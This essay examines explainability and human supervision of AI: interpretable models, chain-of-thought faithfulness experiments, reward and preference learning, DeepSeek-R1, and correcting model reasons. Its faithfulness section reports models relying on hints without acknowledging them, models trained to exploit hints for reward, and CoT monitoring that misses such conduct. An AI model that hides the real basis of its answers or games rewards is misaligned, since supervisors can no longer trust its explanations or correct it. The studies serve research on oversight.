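The students based their answers mainly on whether race and gender appeared, even though the instructions had told them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The groups had only about ten people each, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The researchers designed the explanations to mislead, so the experiment shows that a dishonest vendor could mislead people this way, but not how often ordinary explanation methods do so by accident. In a small follow-up, six other students could question the system, for example about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

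### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should not rely on a black-box model with a separate explanation. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, the user can't tell which 10% it gets wrong. Rudin infers that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the model behind it.

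The next premise is that a model can be simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Interpretable models include short lists of rules, point-scoring systems and sums of separate effects, such as the three-input engine model. Their explanations are faithful because the explanation is the calculation itself. These models also let people add information the model lacks. The supervisor with the faulty oil sensor, for example, could redo the sum. A judge using COMPAS can't easily do the same, and may not know that its score ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

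The argument also depends on simple models being accurate enough. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful facts. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and the team improved its predictions much more by understanding the results and fixing the data.

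Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. A limited dataset often allows many different models with nearly the best possible accuracy, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

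An explanation can leave something out without being false, so the opening premise is too strong. For example, "the bearing failed" can be a true explanation of an engine fault even though it omits most of the physics. But Rudin is right that a user who sees only the explanation can't tell a harmless omission from a serious one.

The premise about accuracy has drawn the most disagreement. Lakkaraju and Bastani write that complex models such as deep neural networks typically perform better, which often makes them preferable. Rudin's best evidence concerns criminal records, credit data and equipment logs, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images. For images, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical examples, such as the head of a particular sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks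 they came from. Rudin's argument offers no similar replacement for a large language model, and the Rashomon argument doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular problem. For an airline, Rudin's case is therefore strong if the system uses a table of sensor values and much weaker if it also uses borescope images and mechanics' notes.

Critics also doubt that people can use these models as intended. Few supervisors could follow a decision tree with 200 branches during a shift, even though the whole tree is open to inspection. Lakkaraju and Bastani cite an experiment in which people found longer explanations harder to simulate accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified. Researchers treated attention, a component that weights different parts of a text, as a built-in explanation of a network's output until later work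 cast doubt on whether that explanation was faithful.

The bail experiment gives Rudin some support on this point. Nine in ten of the students who saw the model's real rules rejected it, because they could see that it used race and gender. The three-rule alternative to COMPAS also uses sex, and anyone who objects can see this in the first line. But noticing that rules use race or sex is easier than working out when they will give a wrong answer.

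Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing effort to build, and that companies earn more from secret ones. Some developers choose interpretable models anyway, as Zhu and colleagues did with the decision trees in their turbine system.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces this text in the same way as any other text, and it may not mention everything that affected the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

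*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers took the hint to have influenced it, after correcting for switches that would happen by chance. They then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint and relied on it. The six types of hint included a user's own guess, a black square beside the answer in a series of examples, and code that seemed to reveal what the grader would accept.

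*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation was not evidence of an honest one. When training had taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged the hints in less than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases that Young could score. Young used another AI model to check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and it did in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. The rate also varied widely with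 the type of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Cases in which it changed the answer | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

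These percentages depend heavily on who or what does the judging. When Young used keyword matching with a panel of three other models for unclear cases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%, which moved it from seventh place to first. Small differences between models in such studies therefore mean little.

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, Redwood Research's replication of the Anthropic study, is the widest recent comparison, covering 30 models up to Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series. Anthropic had written in its safety reports that the test no longer worked because recent Claude models had largely stopped using the hints. The replication found that they all still use them, although less often than older models. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, whereas the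 earlier GPT-5 had been fairly faithful. All 30 models acknowledged hints less often when the hinted answer was correct, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points after the researchers excluded questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint.

The replication did not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1, partly because an older AI judge rated the same reasoning as much less faithful than a newer one did. In one disputed case, a contract law question, DeepSeek-R1 worked through the relevant rule, then wrote that the metadata gave B as the answer and that it "should align with that". The older judge classified the model as having relied on the hint and admitted it. The newer judge assessed that the legal analysis would have led to B anyway, and the text alone isn't enough to determine which judge is right.

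Supervisors often see less than these judges do. The developers of many of the newest commercial models release only a summary of the reasoning. A user may also read just the final answer, which usually mentions hints less often than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. Only the reasoning mentioned the hint in 55.4% of them, and only the final answer did in 0.5%.

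Some researchers think that the hint test makes written reasoning look worse than it is. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models write down steps that help them reach an answer, and that mentioning a hint may not help. On this view, the hint can bias the reasoning at several points while the written steps still help produce the answer. That seems a fair defence of the reasoning as a cause of the answer, but it is less reassuring for a supervisor, who needs to know that the hint influenced the reasoning.

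Researchers change the written steps to test a separate question, whether those steps affect the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. Cutting the reasoning short or deleting steps shows whether the model needs the missing steps, while inserting an error shows whether the model follows its written steps even when they are wrong. *Position* (2026) describes another test, which changes the factor identified as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

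Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how individual reasoning steps affected a model's answer. They stopped the model after each step of a mathematics problem, had it finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and the chance of reaching that answer did not change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of one point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. The two remarks look equally important in the text. AI judges that read the reasoning were better than a simple baseline at picking out the steps that mattered, but fell far short of the best achievable score.

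Steps that changed the likely answer were more common on hard problems. On easy ones, the models were often likely to answer correctly before they wrote anything, so what they wrote made little difference. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may find many more problems easy in this sense. If the pattern holds, a model's written rationale is least reliable as a record of its reasons in the routine cases that make up most of a supervisor's day.

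### What an unfaithful explanation can still do

Suppose the system grounds an aircraft because of its gate number, but an explanation generated by a language model cites engine vibration of 8 mm/s against a fleet average of 3 mm/s. The explanation is unfaithful, but the vibration reading is real and a mechanic can check it. If the engine does vibrate that much, the supervisor has a good reason to ground the aircraft. An unfaithful explanation can therefore help with a decision by pointing to evidence, provided someone can verify it with reasonable effort.

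Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose explanations help people even though they have nothing to do with its answers. The system highlights parts of a text as its reasons, choosing random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations more and make better decisions, because the highlighting is in effect a confidence score. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore warn against treating better decisions as proof that an explanation is faithful.

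Incomplete reasoning can also help people monitor a model for misbehaviour. The evaluation organisation METR concluded from its experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model's reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor it in practice. A monitor can act on one incriminating sentence, even if the model leaves out much else. Finding no such sentence is weaker evidence that the model is behaving well, since models can use hints without mentioning them.

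An unfaithful explanation is a poor guide to the system's next recommendation. After reading about vibration, the supervisor might expect the system to catch the next vibrating engine, but the system will clear that aircraft if it parks at another gate. The explanation can also misdirect the supervisor's feedback. If they report that the vibration sensor was faulty and the developers correct the reading, the recommendation will stay the same, because the system based it on the gate number.

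## Learning from a supervisor and solving problems without one

How much a system needs a supervisor's feedback depends on what else it can learn from. People often call a system that manages without a supervisor "unsupervised", which can mean two things. In machine learning it means that the system learns from past cases without labels, while in everyday speech it means that the system acts without human oversight. A system can be unsupervised in either sense, both, or neither.

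| | A human oversees the decision | No human oversees the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned from labelled answers** | A model trained on past groundings makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides | The same model issues grounding orders itself |
| **Learned without labelled answers** | A program groups flights with similar readings, and an engineer investigates the odd ones | The same program shuts down an engine on a test stand when its readings fit no group |

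A model can learn from human answers without anyone watching what it does, because the labels may come from engineers who left the airline years ago.

Reinforcement learning falls between learning from a supervisor and learning without one. The system tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. It doesn't need a labelled answer for each case, but someone has to decide what earns the reward.

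### Four things a system can learn from

The airline's system could learn from patterns in its data, from a reward, from what experts do, or from what people prefer.

| Source | What the signal contains | What it leaves undetermined | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure in unlabelled data | Which flights resemble each other | Which group needs grounding | Interpreting the groups |
| Automatic check or environment | Whether a result passed | How the system reached it, and anything nobody tests | Building the check, or trying risky actions |
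| Demonstrations and corrections | What an expert would do in this case | Why, and how bad the alternatives are | Expert time |
| Preferences | Which of two options a person likes better | Whether either option is good enough | Many comparisons |

Clustering is the standard way to find structure in unlabelled data. Suppose a program sorts 10,000 flights into two groups by vibration and oil temperature. The groups could separate flights with healthy engines from flights with worn ones, or short flights from long ones, and the readings alone are not enough to determine which. An engineer may be able to identify the groups by inspecting a few engines from each, so that a few labels cover thousands of flights.

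The airline could reward the system with 1 point whenever it grounds an engine and mechanics find a fault, and 0 otherwise. A system that grounds aircraft because of their gate number would earn the same points as one that uses vibration, provided both ground the same aircraft. Learning from rewards also requires the system to try things, so someone has to fly a doubtful engine to find out whether it would have failed. A simulator removes the danger, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the engine.

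An expert's decisions contain more information about what to do, but several motives can fit the same decisions. For example, a supervisor who grounds every vibrating aircraft may want to prevent engine failures or to spare passengers the noise. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that this ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data. If two reward functions lead an expert to behave identically, no number of demonstrations can separate them, and the same holds for preference data if both reward functions produce the same preferences.

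The ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decisions in use. The two motives for grounding an aircraft lead to the same decision until one arrives with a rattling cabin panel and an engine in good condition. Skalse and colleagues therefore compare a data source with its planned use. They also note that combining sources can remove some of the ambiguity.

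*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) combines several of these sources in a clinical setting. It groups patient data into clusters and learns a reward that ranks expert demonstrations and the records of stable patients above those of patients who went into shock. The comparisons come partly from outcomes, so nobody has to compare each pair of patients by hand.

### Turning preferences into scores

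The usual way to learn from preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts a difference between two scores into the probability that a person chooses one option over the other. For options A and B with scores $R_A$ and $R_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Suppose plan A is to inspect an engine tonight where the aircraft stands, and plan B is to fly the aircraft empty to the main base and inspect it there. If the current scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73, so the model predicts that supervisors will choose A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. If they actually choose it in 90, training widens the gap between the scores from 1 to ln(90/10), or about 2.2, where the prediction matches their choices.

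*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied this method to behaviour shown to people in pairs of short video clips. It compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Viewers could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each. If they said they could not compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out.

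Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit just as well as 2 and 1. A supervisor who thinks both plans are dangerous can't express this by choosing between them. The formula also can't separate how strongly supervisors prefer a plan from how carefully they judged it. A gap of 2.2 could mean that A is slightly better and the supervisors judged carefully, or that A is far better and they were tired.

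Each comparison is quick to make, but a set of 1,000 plans contains 499,500 pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that labelling every pair is infeasible, so developers set a budget and label a sample. In its tests on a simulated robot arm, a model that reads images and text supplies the preferences instead of a person. This saves human time, but the robot then learns the model's preferences.

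### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

When each action affects the next situation, a learner that copies an expert may make one mistake and end up somewhere the expert never goes, with no example to copy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how these errors can compound. If a learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations an expert encounters, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. This is a worst case, but some problems reach it.

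Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's answers in the situations that the learner itself reaches. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it reached.
3. The researchers add these answers to all the earlier data and retrain the learner.
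4. They repeat the second and third steps, and keep the version that does best on a separate test.

If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the guaranteed limit on mistakes grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a human expert supplying the steering. The track floats in space, and the kart can fall off. Training on more of the expert's own laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 data points each, and it never fell after fifteen. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that copied it would get stuck right against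 one. The learner trained with DAgger eventually got past, because its training data included the expert's actions for that position.

In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the expert says whether they agree with the learner's action and, if they don't, what the learner should have done. An airline supervisor gives the same kind of feedback by accepting or overriding a recommendation. Past maintenance records contain few badly worn engines because supervisors grounded those engines early. If the system starts clearing engines that supervisors would have grounded, it will encounter levels of wear that the records barely cover.

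DAgger lets the learner make mistakes and records what the expert would do next. That is acceptable for a kart in a video game. A supervisor who blocks a wrong clearance before take-off keeps the aircraft safe, but the system gets no example of what to do after the mistake. The airline would have to collect those examples in a simulator.

### What a supervisor adds to an automatic check

The argument for learning from supervisors starts from the premise that training moves a system toward whatever the training signal rewards, which is almost a definition of training. A system may have other good qualities, but the training does nothing to protect them.

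The next premise is that an automatic check covers only what its designers put into it. The engine reward above gives 1 point for finding a fault and 0 points for an unnecessary grounding, so the highest-scoring strategy is to ground every aircraft. If the airline subtracted 0.2 points for each unnecessary grounding, grounding an aircraft would raise the expected score only when the probability of a fault was above 1 in 6. The airline has to set that penalty by deciding how much delay it will accept to avoid a risk, because sensors can't measure this.

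The argument also depends on the premise that designers cannot write down everything that matters in advance. This premise is the easiest to dispute, since for some tasks, such as chess, a program needs only the rules and the result. In maintenance, however, the acceptable delay may depend on whether another aircraft is free, whether a storm is about to close the airport, or what happened to the same engine type last week. An airline could keep adding such conditions to the check, but it would learn of them from people who had noticed that something was missing.

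People therefore have to specify what they want, either beforehand when they design a check or case by case as supervisors. Supervision can cover situations that nobody foresaw. This does not mean that supervisors are better than a machine at detecting a worn bearing.

Supervisors are also slow, since a program can check thousands of answers while a person reads one. They are inconsistent and may decide the same case differently at the end of a night shift. Sometimes they are less able than the machine. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a similar case against training language models on reasoning written by people, which they argue is hard to collect in quantity, introduces human biases and limits the model to human ways of solving a problem.

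A supervisor's ability limits a system most strictly when the system copies the supervisor. People can often recognise the better of two solutions even when they could produce neither, so a system that learns from their preferences can surpass them, up to the point where they can no longer tell which solution is better. Random inconsistency in their judgments matters less as comparisons accumulate, but mistakes that supervisors share do not average out, and a system can learn to please its raters instead of doing the task well. These limits are therefore a strong objection to using supervisors to judge correctness when a reliable check exists, but a much weaker objection to using them to say what the system is for.

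### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much a language model could learn from checked answers alone. Its researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A program checked the model's mathematics answers against reference answers and ran its code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for placing its reasoning and its answer between the correct markers, but the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

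For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The adjustment for answer $i$ depends on

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, no answer differs from the average and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

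On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human score. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although it had been given no examples of either. Guo and colleagues conclude that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power mattered more than large amounts of human annotation.

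People still supplied part of the signal, since they chose the questions and the reference answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer preprint on the same work, lists 26,000 mathematics problems and 17,000 programming problems among the data. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they were too difficult to check. Answer matching can also fail on simpler problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it "simple but brittle", because a model may solve a problem correctly but write the answer in a different form.

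R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The reward did not discourage this, since a right answer earned the same points in any mixture of languages. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then produced more examples in that style, and people checked them. The researchers trained the base model on thousands of these examples before starting reinforcement learning. They also added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. In later stages, they used about 800,000 more examples and rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

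| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
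| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

The readable examples made the model much better at following instructions and much worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to the small number of examples. Later training made up the loss on AIME, but the final model still scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and on graduate-level science. These figures don't show the effect of readability alone, because each stage changed several things at once.

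The preprint reports a narrower test, in which the researchers trained a smaller model with and without the language-consistency reward. The model mixed languages more and more without the reward, while adding it kept the mixing under control, left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. That loss seems acceptable if a person has to read the reasoning. Computing for the whole project cost about $294,000 at rental prices: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the example data and $82,000 for training R1. This excludes the base model and the annotators' pay.

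DeepSeek chose the readable style partly because it found that users preferred reasoning in the first person, and R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero did. The preprint warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. The rewritten examples and the language reward made the reasoning easier to follow, but neither was a test of whether it was faithful.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small language models on 40 kinds of puzzle to measure how rewarding correct answers affects written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short at successive points, much as Du and colleagues did, to see whether the model used it. To see whether the reasoning was complete, they checked whether another model gave the same answer with the reasoning alone as with both the reasoning and the question.

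In the main experiment, training generally improved accuracy, but the model depended less on its reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the reasoning became less complete in 17. On tasks where dependence and completeness both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly improved about as much, so the reasoning had contributed little. These two measures rose reliably together only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Training the model beforehand on a small set of good worked solutions raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, and it kept accuracy at the same level without any expert examples. Once the researchers had decided what they wanted from the reasoning, a program could check part of it.

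### When a proof checker gives the verdict

Mathematics now has checks for proofs as well as final answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a language model to find flaws in proofs and also checked whether the flaws it reported were real. A proof checker such as Lean is stricter. It takes a statement and proof written in a formal language and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results.

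In September 2026, OpenAI used Lean to check a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began, and writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

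The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, but nobody has to read them to know that the proof is correct, because Lean checked it. Quanta Magazine reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The checker replaces the supervisor in judging whether the proof is correct, whether or not the agents could explain how they found it.

People still decided what to prove. The prize problem has four official versions, two that would establish smoothness and two that would establish breakdown. OpenAI's researchers gave these to separate groups of agents and passed useful ideas between the groups. When other agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement expresses the question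 they meant to ask.

Most operational decisions have no checker like Lean, which can verify a proof because everything that determines the proof's validity is in the file it reads. An engine's safety depends on the condition of a bearing that nobody may have seen, and a program that checks the calculations will not detect that a new temperature sensor reads too high. The supervisor also has to decide before the outcome is known, and afterwards sees only the result of the chosen option. Mechanics who replace a cracked blade never find out whether it would have lasted another flight. Even with all the facts, the airline would still have to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

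Guo and colleagues had a similar difficulty with writing, for which they could not build a dependable reward. For tasks they could not check reliably, they used human annotation and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps, because a model can find ways to score well without doing the task better.

An airline can still automate part of the check. A program can compare vibration with the limit in the maintenance manual, confirm that a spare part is in stock, and reject a repair plan whose steps are in a forbidden order. If a recommendation passes these tests and the supervisor overrides it, the developers need the supervisor's reasons to find out whether the tests omit something important.

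## Letting the supervisor correct the machine's reasons

A supervisor who can only override wrong recommendations cannot correct a system that reaches the right one for a bad reason. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to detect a fungal disease in sugar beet from images of small discs cut from the leaves. Each disc lay on agar, a jelly containing nutrients. One network used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph, and reached 99% accuracy. When the researchers checked which parts of the images it relied on, they found that it was recognising diseased leaves by the agar, even when the leaf itself had visible spots. Agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from agar under healthy ones.

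Leaves in a field don't lie on agar, so the network might be useless there. But a biologist who checked only its answers would confirm nearly all of them, and every confirmation would give the network another example in which agar predicts disease. Correcting the remaining 1% would not help much either. The right answers fit a rule about leaf tissue and a rule about agar equally well, so training on them would not favor either rule.

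A model can also learn a bad reason from accurate records. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) recounts the case of a model meant to set priorities among pneumonia patients. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital, which was true in the data because hospitals had given them better care. But asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a hospital that followed the model could have withdrawn the care that kept these patients safe. A doctor checking the labels would have found no mistakes, and so needed a way to correct what the model had learned about asthma.

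### TEIRESIAS

In the 1970s, Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS, a program that let an expert correct the rules of MYCIN, a medical advice program that could answer WHY and HOW questions. Davis (1979) reproduces a complete session in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*.

MYCIN has concluded that a patient has a bloodstream infection, probably caused by *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert says that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus* should be. TEIRESIAS offers to guide the search for the fault, and the expert accepts.

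The program starts with the bacterium that MYCIN should not have listed and displays the rule responsible, Rule 184. The rule applies when the organism's category is unknown and the organism is rod-shaped, has a negative result on a standard stain, and can grow with or without oxygen. Together, these findings count as weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas*. The expert replies that the rule is correct but should not have applied to this patient, because MYCIN should have been able to work out that the organism's category was Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.

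TEIRESIAS next displays two rules that could have established that category and marks the condition that blocked each one. One rule applies only if the stain result is unknown, and the other only if the patient caught the infection in hospital. The expert confirms that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied here, so a rule must be missing.

By this point the expert has a much narrower question to answer than at the start. Davis contrasts two ways of questioning an expert. One is to ask what information a program should have about a patient. The other is to show the expert one mistake, along with all the facts and rules behind it, and ask what the expert knows that is missing from the program. The second question is easier to answer, and it can bring out knowledge the expert has never put into words.

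The expert types a new rule in English: if the infection is a primary bloodstream infection and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS, which relies mainly on keywords, misreads these two conditions as four, including one that the patient caught the infection in hospital. But it prints its interpretation before using it, and the expert fixes the errors with a few commands.

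TEIRESIAS also compares the new rule with the existing ones. Most rules that infer category from the infection and the sample site also include how the organism entered the body. TEIRESIAS therefore suggests adding that the organism entered through the gut, as it did in this patient, and the expert agrees. The expert rejects another suggestion, that the rule also infer the organism's identity.

Finally, the expert types a reason for the change, and TEIRESIAS stores it with the new rule. MYCIN runs the case again and now lists *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. The one new rule corrects all three errors. Rule 184 no longer applies because the category is known, and another rule that depends on the category can now add the two missing bacteria.

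The session is a demonstration rather than a test, because Davis created the fault by deleting a rule from MYCIN and also played the expert. He expected the method to work best late in a system's development, when only a few rules are missing. Rerunning the case shows that the new rule works for this patient, but the rule might cause errors for others, a problem Davis considered only briefly. The condition about the gut may also be too narrow, since TEIRESIAS took it from the same patient.

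The method works because MYCIN's explanations consist of the rules it uses, so an expert who changes the explanation also changes the reasoning. A neural network has no rule about agar that a biologist could find and delete. Later methods therefore need a way to turn a correction into a change in what the model learns.

### Explanatory debugging

Some statistical models are still simple enough for people to edit directly. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. For each message, it shows the words that influenced the sorting, with larger type for stronger evidence. A separate chart has two bars for every word the model uses, one for each topic. Users can add or remove words, or drag a bar up to make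 a word count more towards that topic.

The model, called naive Bayes, estimates how likely each word is to occur in each topic. For word $n$ and topic $c$, the estimate is

$$\Pr(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

where $F_{nc}$ is the number of times the word appears in the messages already labelled with that topic, and the sums run over all the words. The term $p_{nc}$ adds imaginary occurrences. It is normally 1, so that a word the model has not yet seen in a topic doesn't get a probability of zero. When a user drags a bar up, EluciDebug raises $p_{nc}$, as if the word had appeared more often.

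EluciDebug increases $p_{nc}$ in proportion as new labels arrive, so that such a correction does not fade. Suppose "goalie" has appeared 3 times in hockey messages and a user raises $p_{nc}$ to 9. The correction then makes up 9 of the 12 occurrences in the numerator, or 75%. If $p_{nc}$ stayed at 9, that share would fall to 9 of 39, or 23%, once the word had appeared 30 times.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the program on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The model started with only ten labelled messages, and participants had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label more messages.

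| | Full program | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 score with the words used in the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score when the model used every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

On average, people with the full program removed seven of the ten original words from the model's reasons and added 34 new ones. They also scored 52% higher on a test of how the model worked. They got better results from far fewer labels, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers retrained the models on all the words (last row of the table). The people who could only label had labelled almost four times as many messages, and a model that used every word could benefit from the extra labels.

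Correcting reasons therefore seems most useful when labels are scarce, as they would be for a rare engine fault. The experiment doesn't show whether the explanations or the word controls made the difference, because the second group had neither. The researchers also didn't plant a misleading cue for participants to find. In the leaf-disease case, 182 more labels would not have helped, because every label also fits the wrong rule.

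### A penalty for using the wrong inputs

Ross and colleagues (a different Ross from the one behind DAgger) found a way to correct the reasons of a neural network during training. They use the network's gradients as its explanation. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. A person marks the inputs that should not matter, and training then penalises the network for being sensitive to them. Training minimises this quantity, called the loss:

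$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{size}}$$

Its three terms are:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{answers}} &= -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log q_{nk} \\
L_{\text{reasons}} &= \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\Bigl(\sum_k \frac{\partial \log q_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\Bigr)^2 \\
L_{\text{size}} &= \sum_i \theta_i^2
\end{aligned}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. For example $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $q_{nk}$ is the probability the network assigns to answer $k$. The term is small when the network assigns the correct answer a high probability.

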